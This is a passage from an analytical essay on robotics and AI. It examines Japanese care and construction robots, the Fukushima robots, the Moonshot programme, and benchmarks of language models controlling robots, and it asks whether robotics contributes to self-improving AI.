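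The data covered 857 nursing homes in 2017. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff. With the subsidy method, having a robot was estimated to increase the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total employees by about 26%. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

All the growth was among "non-regular" employees, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. The estimates for regular employees were slightly negative but not statistically significant. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the survey didn't record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time carers would count as having more staff even though nobody got more care.

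The estimate also seems too large. An average home had 42 care workers, so 28% more would be about twelve people. That is a lot to attribute to robots when the most common kind was a monitoring system. The method depends on the assumption that subsidies affected staffing only through robots. The researchers controlled for other subsidies and local conditions, but a prefecture keen on robots might have helped its nursing homes in ways nobody measured.

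*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) used later data, from surveys of homes in 2020 and 2022, and found a much smaller relationship. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with a 3% increase in caregiver staffing, or about 1.2 people. An increase of one person is more plausible than an increase of twelve, but these are correlations, and they concern the number of robots rather than whether a home had any, so the two results are not directly comparable.

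Lee and colleagues also found fewer bedsores and less use of restraints in homes with more robots, which suggests better care. Homes with robots that help residents with daily physical activities had more falls, perhaps because frail residents were trying to move around more.

Both studies suggest that care robots help homes keep their workers and don't replace them. Staffing rules are not the main reason. Japan requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, but long-term homes averaged one for every 1.2, so they could have cut many staff without breaking the rule. The robots made human labour somewhat easier to get but not unnecessary, so they don't support the claim that robots could transform the physical world without it. More capable robots might have a different effect, since none of the robots in these studies could dress a resident without help.

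### What care robots contribute to AI

The care robot programme's targets in Japan's 2015 robot strategy included raising from 60% to 80% the share of people who want to use robots when providing care, and reducing carers' risk of back pain. A lifting machine that doesn't learn could meet both targets, and improving AI was never the programme's main aim.

Nobody seems to have counted how many care robots learn. The health ministry's survey sorts them by task, and many of the tasks don't require learning. A bath lift, for example, can do the same thing every time. The clearest examples of robots that learn are communication robots. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Robots for Ageing Societies* describes three: the robot dog Aibo, which learns to recognise its owner's face; LOVOT, a cuddly robot that uses machine learning to generate its movements; and PALRO, which remembers what people like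 to talk about. Few care homes have such devices, as the table shows. Some newer monitoring systems also use AI, so the share of care robots that involve some machine learning may be considerable, but learning to recognise a face or remember a favourite topic is not learning how to build better AI.

The data from these machines have limited uses too. A mattress sensor records how elderly people sleep, which could help doctors and carers. It doesn't record anyone performing a task, so researchers can't use its data to train a robot to perform one. For that, they usually need recordings that match what a robot sensed with how it moved. AIREC can produce such recordings, and its data on how to handle a frail human body would be valuable because hardly anyone else has any. But these data would mostly help people build care robots, and it's hard to see how they would help an AI system design a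 better AI system.

There is little sign that any result from Japan's care robots has contributed to general AI. Ideas appear to move mostly from AI to the robots, which fits the argument that AI helps robotics more than robotics helps AI. Sugano's *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, a presentation on AIREC, includes a plan to connect language AI with real-world information. The robot would then benefit from advances that other people made without robots.

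However, Japan's care robots of the 2010s aren't strong evidence against the embodiment thesis, because a machine that doesn't learn can't show whether having a body helps with learning. They show only that a country can use many robots without getting much closer to general AI.

### Moonshot Goal 3

The Japanese government has one programme that treats robots as a way to develop more intelligent machines. Goal 3 of its Moonshot research programme calls for AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, become more intelligent and act alongside people by 2050. Gray (2026) did fieldwork at the AIREC laboratory and, in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, describes the Moonshot plans as part of a wider Japanese effort to prepare for living with robots.

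AIREC is one of the Goal 3 projects. Sugano wants to turn AI from "software" into "software + hardware" and expects AI and robots to "co-evolve". He means that better AI would make a flexible body more useful, and a body that can handle people and objects gently would give the AI more to learn from.

The method is called deep predictive learning. A person shows the robot how to do a task, and a neural network learns to predict the robot's next sensor and joint readings. The robot then moves to match the prediction, correcting itself as new readings arrive. An earlier robot learned a folding task from fewer than a hundred trials, though with only a limited variety of objects.

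Sugano's plans for AIREC's body include soft joints, artificial body fluids for cooling and lubrication, and simple emotions based on the James–Lange theory, which holds that an emotion is a person's perception of changes in their own body. These plans resemble those for Cog. Brooks and Stein wanted heat sensors on Cog's motors for similar reasons.

This is a serious attempt to develop AI and a body together, and it has much better learning methods than Cog had. If it worked, it would support the view that a body helps a machine become intelligent. But Sugano's own measure of progress is a scale of autonomy:

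- Level 1: a robot can do one particular task.
- Level 2, planned for 2025: it can do several kinds of housework and medical work in a routine way.
- Level 3, planned for 2030: it cooperates with people on simple housework, nursing care and medical treatment.
- Level 4, planned for 2040: it does many tasks semi-autonomously, including minimally invasive treatment.
- Level 5, planned for after 2050: it works fully autonomously, even on invasive medical procedures.

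None of these levels requires a robot to improve its own learning algorithm or design its successor. A robot could reach Level 5 and perform surgery alone while people still did all the research needed to improve the next one. Researchers drive the loop of improvement in this plan, although the word "co-evolve" could also describe a loop of self-improvement.

Another Goal 3 project, led by Kanako Harada of the University of Tokyo, comes closer to recursive self-improvement. It is developing AI robots that do science, starting with delicate laboratory tasks in the life sciences. The government hopes that by 2050 such systems will discover important scientific principles by thinking and acting on their own.

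A robot scientist could supply results from physical experiments, which AI on a server lacks. Salvaggio argued that self-improvement needs a signal from outside the loop, and the result of a real experiment is a very good one. Forethought noted that research on computer hardware needs physical experiments, so robots that could run them day and night might speed up the design of better chips. This potential to run experiments is the best reason to think that Japan's robotics research could contribute to an intelligence explosion.

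But the link is indirect, because experiments on cells don't improve AI unless somebody finds a way to apply the results. Human technicians can already run experiments for an AI system, though more slowly, so robot laboratories could speed up self-improvement without being necessary to start it. The date is also a problem, because AI systems without bodies were solving famous mathematical problems in 2026, 24 years before Goal 3 is due.

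### The 2026 plans and competition from China

Japan has since become much more ambitious about robotics. *'No one's raising their hand'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the economy ministry said it hoped Japan would hold 30% of the world market for "physical AI" by 2040, meaning AI that controls machines. It also cites the investment firm Franklin Templeton's figure of $6.3 billion for robotics investment under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. That is about twenty times what the government reportedly spent on care robots in two decades, although the new money covers much more than care.

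The motive is still the shortage of workers. The robots would work in warehouses, factories and data centres. Robots in data centres would be more directly relevant to the Singularity than robots in nursing homes, because they could take over some of the physical work that keeps AI running.

Japan's economy ministry puts the country's share of the world market for industrial robots at about 70%. But factory robots usually repeat set movements in a controlled space, so success with them doesn't guarantee success with humanoids, which have to cope with stairs, clutter and people.

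China may have an advantage in collecting training data for robots. Asia Times (2026) credits Japan with successfully exporting Paro and Pepper, but describes China as rapidly expanding the market with cheaper, mass-produced machines and new humanoids. Low prices could help AI development as well as sales, because every robot at work can record data for training the next version. Sugano's plan for AIREC includes public trials with ten prototypes. A manufacturer with thousands of humanoids in use could collect far more data, if the robots' tasks were useful for training.

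## Japan's robots for construction work

Japan's care robots mostly help carers do their jobs, but some of its construction robots have taken over jobs that people used to do. Construction is also more closely connected to the Singularity than care work is, because somebody has to build the data centres and chip factories that AI depends on.

### The first wave

Japanese contractors started developing robots around 1980, after carmakers had used them to raise productivity. Most early machines did one job. In the early 1980s Shimizu, one of the country's largest contractors, built a robot that sprayed fireproofing onto steel beams. *Research & development on robotic systems for assembly and finishing work* describes another that finished floors, which plasterers had done by hand. The right settings depended on how hard the surface was, which was difficult to measure, so people ran the robot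 by remote control. At its first site, in 1987, the robot and two operators finished 600 to 700 square metres a day, four to five times as efficient as comparable work by hand.

In the early 1990s Shimizu and its competitor Obayashi tried to automate the construction of whole high-rises. They put a covered factory on top of each unfinished building, where automated cranes moved columns and beams into place. When a storey was complete, jacks raised the factory so that work could start on the next one.

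By then contractors had announced well over a hundred kinds of building robot, but few lasted. 槌田 (2021) interviewed Koji Hamada, who leads the contractors' federation's group on building robots, for the federation article *施工ロボットは建設現場の夢を見るか？*. Hamada said that replacing a single craft, such as plastering, wasn't enough to raise productivity, and that some robots were built partly for publicity. Research slowed when Japan's economic bubble burst. One remote-controlled machine did sell in the hundreds. It lifted glass and other heavy materials, which had taken several people, and its interchangeable attachments made it useful to many trades.

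Civil engineers had a more urgent reason to use such machines. After Mount Unzen erupted in 1990, the area was too dangerous to enter, so contractors cleared it with excavators controlled from a safe distance. Iku Sato, Hamada's counterpart in civil engineering, doesn't count these excavators as robots, because his group uses the term only for machines that act autonomously, and these still need an operator.

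### Autonomous machines at a dam

The contractor Kajima has gone furthest in doing without operators. Its A4CSEL system uses ordinary construction machines. Kajima fits each one with satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer, according to *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture. A machine stops automatically when its sensors detect a person or an obstacle.

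Kajima has used the system at Naruse Dam in northern Japan since 2020. The dam is made of sand and gravel mixed with cement, and building it means repeating the same few steps. Dump trucks deliver the material, bulldozers spread it in a layer, and rollers compact it.

*自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション*, by the Kajima engineers 出石 and 浜本 (2024), explains how software organises this work. A planning program uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many schedules, keeps the better ones and recombines them. The program takes about ten minutes to plan a 12-hour shift with about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. A second program sends out the tasks and checks for delays. The software in each machine corrects for small problems, such as bumpy ground or a load in slightly the wrong place. Kajima developed the controls using AI methods and recordings of skilled operators.

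The software can also work in ways that would be hard for people. For example, the trucks reverse for up to 600 metres to reach the bulldozers, which saves the time needed to turn around.

In 2023 Kajima moved the control room to Odawara, 400 kilometres from the dam according to Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT (*「i-Construction 2.0」の 2025 年度の取組予定をまとめました*, 2025). Three people there supervise 14 machines, with shifts covering day and night. Other operators use remote-controlled excavators to shape the slopes at the edges, because that work is too irregular to automate. In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic metres of material, a Japanese record for one month.

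The record doesn't show how much of the speed came from automation. Naruse is a huge site where conveyor belts bring material to the trucks, and 出石 and 浜本 don't say what a conventional crew would have achieved there. The saving in labour is clearer, because three people supervise 14 machines that would ordinarily need 14 drivers, although this comparison leaves out the engineers who develop and maintain the system.

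A dam is also about the easiest place to automate, since it is large and repetitive and contractors can keep people away from the machines. When Kajima tried the system on a smaller earthmoving job near Sendai, it automated only one bulldozer and one roller, and people drove the four dump trucks. But the supervisor worked for the earthmoving company and had needed only a short training course, so people outside Kajima can now run the system. 出石 and 浜本 think that the cost of converting machines and setting up a fast network is still a barrier for small sites. They also want a law or guidelines on who is responsible for accidents.

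### Robots for welding and ceilings

Working inside a building is harder for robots. Hamada points out that satellite signals are weak there and that finishing the interior takes a series of manual jobs.

In 2018 Shimizu demonstrated two construction robots. The Construction Index describes Robo-Buddy, which puts up ceiling boards. Its sensors find the ceiling's metal frame, then one of its two arms holds a board in place while the other screws it on. The second robot, Robo-Welder, joins steel columns. Its software chooses how to fill the channel between two pieces of steel with welding material, and two of the robots usually work on one column.

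Kajima has since developed a more automated welding robot, which moves along a track around the column, according to Daily Engineering & Construction News' *Kajima Develops Fully Automated Welding Robot for Large Steel Columns*. It measures the groove, welds it and changes tools to remove the slag, the waste crust that forms on a weld. One operator can supervise several robots remotely while doing something else. Kajima has tried the robot on some columns at a site in Yokohama.

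Shimizu said its robots cut the number of workers needed for each task to about a third or a quarter. But Claims Journal (2018) also reports that Masahiro Indo, the Shimizu executive in charge of construction technology, estimated the robots could handle only 1% of construction work. If that means 1% of the labour, the robots would save less than 1% of the total, however well they worked. As in the first wave, productivity on one task was a poor guide to productivity on the whole site.

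Safety also limited the robots' use. According to The Star's *Construction robots weld bolt lift to beat worker shortage* (2018), Shimizu planned to use them only on night shifts, when no workers would be nearby.

### The robots that went into Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant had no digital monitoring, so its owner, TEPCO, couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor buildings, and radiation made it dangerous to send people in. Japan had some of the most famous humanoid robots in the world, but the first robots used at the plant after the disaster came from an American company.

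Rodney Brooks, who built Cog, was also a founder of that company, iRobot. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, he writes that iRobot donated six robots and taught TEPCO's staff to use them. Four were PackBot 510s, which weigh 18 kilograms and have a long arm. They opened doors, measured radiation and sent back pictures of pipes and pressure dials. Sometimes they worked in pairs, with one relaying the other's radio signal. The other two, 710s weighing 157 kilograms each, moved debris, cut through fences and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner.

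The operators watched the camera images and decided where each robot should go, whether it should try to climb a pile of debris and how it should turn each door handle. The robots' software could build a map, plan a path, turn the robot upright after a fall and retrace its route if it lost contact. Brooks calls this AI simple and "un-sexy", but it worked in a wrecked building.

Brooks contrasts these machines with the humanoids that companies show to the public. A team, usually of six people, controls such a robot from off stage, and the props have to be in exactly the right place. If someone moves a staircase, the robot fails without detecting that it has failed. Brooks doesn't name the robots, but his description of one with bent knees and a dark visor sounds like Honda's ASIMO. He concludes that the humanoids had no chance of helping at Fukushima. Brooks had an interest in praising iRobot's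 products, but the roboticist Satoshi Tadokoro, who later sent his own robots to the plant, agreed that the shutdown would have taken considerably longer without PackBots.

A Japanese robot, Quince, did go in later. It came from the Chiba Institute of Technology, moved on tank-like tracks and could climb stairs. 槌田 reports that it reached the fifth floor of a reactor building and helped find a route where radiation was low enough for people. Workers could then put an undamaged spray pipe back into service and start pumping water again. TEPCO's staff had practised with Quince more than 200 times in a replica of the building. When one of them wanted it to back up at a certain point, the engineers changed the software in about two hours.

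The disaster inspired an American contest for rescue robots, with tasks such as driving a car, turning a valve and crossing rubble. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) entered a humanoid in 2015 and came tenth. Takeshi Sakaguchi, one of its researchers, called the result a crushing defeat. He said wheels or tracks were better for some of the tasks, but AIST still wanted a general-purpose machine that could work wherever people do.

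### A humanoid that puts up plasterboard

AIST's *Development of a Humanoid Robot Prototype, HRP-5P, Capable of Heavy Labor* (2018) describes the institute's next humanoid, which is 182 centimetres tall, weighs 101 kilograms and can move in 37 independent ways. Sensors in its head measure its surroundings in three dimensions about once every three seconds. A neural network recognises ten types of object with at least 90% precision, even in dim light.

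In a mock-up of a house under construction, the robot attached a sheet of plasterboard to a wall without human help. Sakaguchi describes the sequence in detail in 阪口 (2019), *人間と同じ重労働が可能な人間型ロボット試作機 HRP-5Pの開発*:

1. The robot maps the room and walks to a stack of boards.
2. It leans its thighs against the stack so that it can reach across without falling, hooks the top board with its fingers and slides it out.
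3. It lifts the board, which weighs about 11 kilograms, and leans back for balance while turning it upright.
4. It carries the board to the wall. The board blocks its view and its feet slip, so it uses its map to correct its path. The corrections are small, because a long step might make it knee the board.
5. It holds the board against the wall with its left hand and picks up an electric screwdriver with its right. A camera in its palm finds a marker on the tool, and a force sensor in its wrist detects when the palm touches the handle. If the grip fails, it tries again.
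6. It puts the first screw in at mid-height, where it can push hardest. Once the board is secure, it takes hold of the wall frame to steady itself and puts in more screws.

The researchers had prepared much of the plasterboard work for the robot. Its hand couldn't pull the trigger of an ordinary screwdriver, so they gave the tool a new handle and a wireless switch. They had also worked out the sequence of movements, and someone could take over if an error stopped the robot. Its neural network had learned only to recognise objects, not to put up plasterboard.

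AIST doesn't say how long HRP-5P took to do the job or how often it succeeded, and New Atlas describes the robot as accurate but "undeniably slow". It was a research prototype, so this isn't a serious criticism, but the demonstration gives no reason to think a contractor would have saved money by using it.

Takayuki Furuta, whose laboratory built Quince, thinks specialised machines are better than general-purpose ones while the technology is immature. He worked on a robot that rolls along a grid of steel reinforcing bars, finds each crossing with a laser and ties the bars together with wire. He expects specialised and general-purpose robots to merge eventually, perhaps into a humanoid with a bar-tying robot on its arm.

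### The government's targets

In April 2024 the government announced a plan to automate construction sites. MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」を策定しました* (2024) sets a target for 2040 of reducing the labour needed on site by at least 30%, which the ministry equates with raising productivity by a factor of 1.5. (Doing the same work with 30% fewer people would actually raise it by a factor of about 1.43.)

Progress is fast in percentage terms, but the numbers are still small. MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026) gives these figures for the ministry's own projects:

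| Projects using | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous machines | 4 | 9 |
| Remote-controlled machines | 21 | 41 |
| Site data to improve the flow of work | 45 | 111 |

The autonomous projects now include river, road and coastal work as well as dams. On one coastal job, a local company used a remote-controlled excavator to load a self-driving dump truck.

Some of the savings don't involve robots. On a road project in Hokkaido, the contractor tracked its trucks, saw where they were getting stuck and gave them a place to turn around. Along with a bigger excavator bucket and better use of waiting time, this shortened the job by eight days and saved 80 worker-days. In trials, software that judges the consistency of wet concrete from camera images cut the number of people needed for the test from seven to one.

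The ministry's timetable is cautious. In its February slides, *建設施工行政* (2026), MLIT envisages autonomous machines becoming standard for certain kinds of large earthworks in six to ten years, and autonomous construction at large sites in 11 to 15. It also wants to develop AI for construction machines, partly through OPERA, an open platform that lets the same program control machines from different manufacturers. Some companies are moving faster. *New partnership to develop autonomous tech for construction equipment* (Dharma, 2025) reports that the equipment maker Komatsu and two partners aim to have autonomous dump trucks in practical use by fiscal 2027.

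### What construction robots could do for AI

The machines at Naruse Dam have replaced drivers, but that doesn't improve AI. Kajima uses recordings of skilled operators to improve its bulldozers' controls, and people still do the research that improves the next version. HRP-5P benefited from neural networks, but there is no sign that its plasterboard work improved them.

Construction robots could help AI indirectly by collecting data. MLIT plans to standardise the data from building sites so that developers can use them, and a model trained on such data might learn things about soil, weight and friction that are hard to learn from text. That would matter if general AI needs this knowledge. But the plan is to use the data to build better construction machines. None of these machines does AI research, so they are unlikely to start or drive self-improvement.

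These robots could still matter later, if self-improving AI needed more chip factories and data centres than people could build. Those buildings need earthworks, steel frames and ceilings, and Japanese robots can already do some of each. But the buildings also need a lot of pipework, cabling and delicate equipment, which none of these robots installs. If robots did half of the labour on a project, the same workforce could build at most twice as much. Even meeting the government's target for 2040 would not be nearly enough to produce explosive growth.

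However, progress might not stay so gradual. 出石 and 浜本 point out that a contractor can copy a program onto any number of machines but has to train human operators one at a time. Many of the machines already exist. The excavators at Unzen and the PackBots at Fukushima could do useful work while a person watched the screen and made the decisions. An AI system that could replace that person would make remote-controlled machines autonomous without rebuilding them. This supports the view that capable AI would advance robotics more than robotics would advance AI. AI wouldn't be enough for every job, though, because no software could have enabled HRP-5P's hand to pull the trigger of an ordinary screwdriver.

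## Language models that control robots

Companies are trying to use AI to control robots that would otherwise need a human operator. Some of the strongest candidates are general-purpose language models, which can take in pictures as well as text. This work is a good test of whether robotics has been advancing AI or AI has been advancing robotics, because it connects the two so closely.

### Moravec's paradox

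Tasks that people find easy have long been hard for computers, and vice versa. Programs could play draughts respectably when no robot could pick up the pieces as well as a small child. Hans Moravec pointed this out in the 1980s, and people now call it Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox is that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make those skills very good and almost effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are clumsy at it. Rodney Brooks concluded from the same history that reasoning depends on perception and movement. The paradox is the weaker claim that perception and movement are harder to engineer, which suggests that AI would master reasoning first and physical manipulation last. So far that looks about right. In November 2026, the same month AI proved VP ≠ VNP, nine leading language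 models tried to load a simulated washing machine, and none of them loaded a single item.

Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* gives a common version of the paradox, in which reasoning needs very little computing and sensorimotor skills need a lot. That version is outdated, because the largest models today are the ones that reason. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* puts the biggest robot-control models in wide use at about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with an estimated trillions for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't show that movement is the easier problem, since robot models have to be small partly so that they can respond quickly.

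### From a camera image to a movement

Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model only as a planner. The model could work out that, to clean up a spill, the robot needed to get a rag and go to the spill. Other software had to control the robot's movements to pick up the rag, which turned out to be harder than planning.

In 2023 Google introduced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. RT-2 worked roughly like this:

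1. Engineers took a language model that had already learned from text and images on the web.
2. They trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, which matched camera images and instructions with the movements the robot had made.
3. In use, the model received a new camera image and an instruction, such as to put an apple in a bowl.
4. It produced a string of numbers, much as it would otherwise have produced words. The numbers gave the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the robot's arm.
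5. Ordinary control software ran the motors until the gripper got there. Then the camera took another picture and the cycle began again.

The web training helps because no set of demonstrations can include every object and every way of asking for it. In Google's own tests, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. Its predecessor RT-1, which had no web-trained language model at its core, succeeded in 32%. The web training taught RT-2 about objects and words but gave it no new physical skills. It could only apply the movements in its demonstrations to new situations.

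RT-2 was also slow. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Later VLAs were faster because they were smaller. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement.

Another solution is to split the work by speed. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a humanoid with three networks. The top one handles language and planning, the middle one connects the sensors to the joints and runs 200 times a second, and the bottom one corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. As in Brooks's walking robot, the lower layers don't have to wait for the upper ones. Brooks's team wrote that robot's reflexes by hand, but Figure's bottom network learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and replaced 109,504 lines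 of handwritten code.

Robotics companies now normally start from a model with broad training. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks does this. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which a model with broad training matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. Some companies do this early training on simulations or robot recordings instead of web text, so the comparison supports broad training in general more than training on language in particular.

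### Packing car parts

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model so far. A second model reasons about the scene and plans the steps, and the VLA moves the robot's arms and hands.

The best-known test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes how Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, a job the industry calls kitting. The robot succeeded 96% of the time and corrected some of its own mistakes. The models had a few weeks of extra training first, and Apptronik's chief executive said they lost very little performance when they moved into the factory.

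This is an impressive result because the robot was working in a real factory with loose parts, which earlier factory robots could rarely handle. But it was a pilot of one repetitive job. The 96% figure would also mean much more if it counted whole trays rather than brackets, because a robot with a 96% success rate per bracket would fill a ten-bracket tray without a mistake only about two times in three. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots that pick up goods already succeed more than 99% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said eliminating the last 4% of failures would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones.

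The number of attempts also affects how precise a measured success rate is. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts, its true success rate could be from 80.5% to 95.9%.

The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its own VLA on a wider variety of tasks. The model attempted 312 tasks on real robots without being trained for any of them and succeeded in 55.1%, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). The tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap of about 40 percentage points fits Parada's remark about having to choose.

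### A humanoid with a language model in charge

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is specialized for robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) instead tested nine general-purpose language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models moved the robot by writing and running code.

Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Three of the tasks required it to work something out and then act on the answer: playing a given melody on a toy piano, delivering checkmate in one move, and adding a number on an abacus. In the others, the robot had to:

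- carry a box to a shelf;
- put a dish in a dishwasher;
- load a washing machine;
- fit a part onto a cart arriving on a conveyor;
- pour water through a coffee dripper;
- water plants;
- walk to a goal without disturbing any packages.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model always succeeded at walking to the goal. The nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Astra could do the sum but not the laundry, which is consistent with Moravec's paradox.

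The robot's hands were the main problem. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got the box onto the shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In an extra test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

These results have limitations. A simulated kettle may not behave quite like a real one. A separate controller kept the humanoid balanced, so the perfect walking scores show only that the models could navigate. The robot also spent most of each session standing still while it waited for the model's output, which would be a serious drawback in a factory.

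Another test, Robots' Last Exam, gave nine models 16 complete jobs in simulated places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that each model tried the jobs in two ways. With free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. No model finished any when controlling a simulated robot with a torso and two arms. The body made the jobs harder because its arms had limited reach and wrist rotation. Long jobs were also much harder than short tasks, of which Fable 5.2 completed 46 out of 80.

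### How quickly this changed

In July 2026, general-purpose models were still poor at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether models could move a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time and many never succeeded, whereas a specialised VLA scored 86% on the same kind of task, according to Understanding Robots. No model got a fallen humanoid to stand up.

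The models did better when they supervised a VLA and overruled it where necessary, but the VLA still did better alone. Earlier models ruined most of its work, while the best recent ones preserved most of it. The strongest models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In tests by the robotics evaluator Robocurve, Claude Fable 5 had put a block in a bowl 5% of the time, and Astra did it 95% of the time. Astra could give the exact positions for the gripper itself instead of leaving the movements to a smaller model. It briefly topped the robot benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of the specialist models.

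Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked more closely at that benchmark and found that Astra excelled at tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes in a rack, and the best specialised models did better on these. Astra might not have won if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

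Progress continued after September. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. In late November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in an index of robot benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

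The models are still extremely slow and expensive to use for physical work. In one of Robocurve's experiments, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost $164.34 an attempt. With the same arms and better control software, it succeeded in all ten attempts, in 4 minutes and for $12.72, which is still slow for such a simple task.

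### Hands, data or control

Researchers disagree about what robots still lack, and Brooks emphasises touch. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that training humanoids on videos of people doing things won't make them dexterous, because videos leave out what the hands feel. Someone with numb fingertips takes far longer to light a match, however well they can see it. Brooks thinks AI for speech and images succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture the right data, but he sees no such tradition for touch. He is also sceptical about language models. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he said in an interview quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, an online discussion of an article by Samuel Greengard.

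Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a similar case about hardware. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand it mentions has 94 touch sensors. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 could lift only nine, though that robot dates from about 2010. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the top robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, and that a bigger problem is building a robot that can repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years.

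Robots have also done more without touch than experts expected. The roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult household challenges, assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence had done both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. This is substantial but partial evidence against the claim that dexterity needs touch. Rivière and Denain note that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and that the company's success rate on the Olympic tasks averaged around 52%. Robot developers also seem to think touch is useful. The fingertips of Figure's robots can detect a force of three grams, and Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on 5,000 hours of data that included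 touch.

Five-fingered hands are harder to control than simple grippers because they have more joints. Gemini Robotics 2, the previous version, could unscrew a light bulb with five-fingered hands 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With simple grippers, it succeeded at general picking and placing 74.2% of the time.

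Others blame the shortage of training data. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but hardly anyone had recorded a robot's joint movements and sensor readings while it washed dishes. A robot can record at most 24 hours of experience a day, and its mistakes can break things. Google once ran a room full of robot arms that practised around the clock, but later closed it. The shortage probably explains why robots have trouble with new objects and places. Rivière and Denain consider this trouble the main obstacle to using robots more widely.

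Simulation may help. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* describes a system that learned from more than 42 million simulated grasps and could then open real drawers and doors without any real training data for those tasks. GPT-6 Astra challenges the data argument in a different way. If a model that nobody designed for robots can outperform many that learned from robot demonstrations, such demonstrations can't be the only way to progress. But specialist models do better on precise tasks, which suggests that demonstrations still help.

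### Binder's argument from remote work

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks the main limit on robots is control. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them would take spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. A system with those skills would only need to be connected to actuators.

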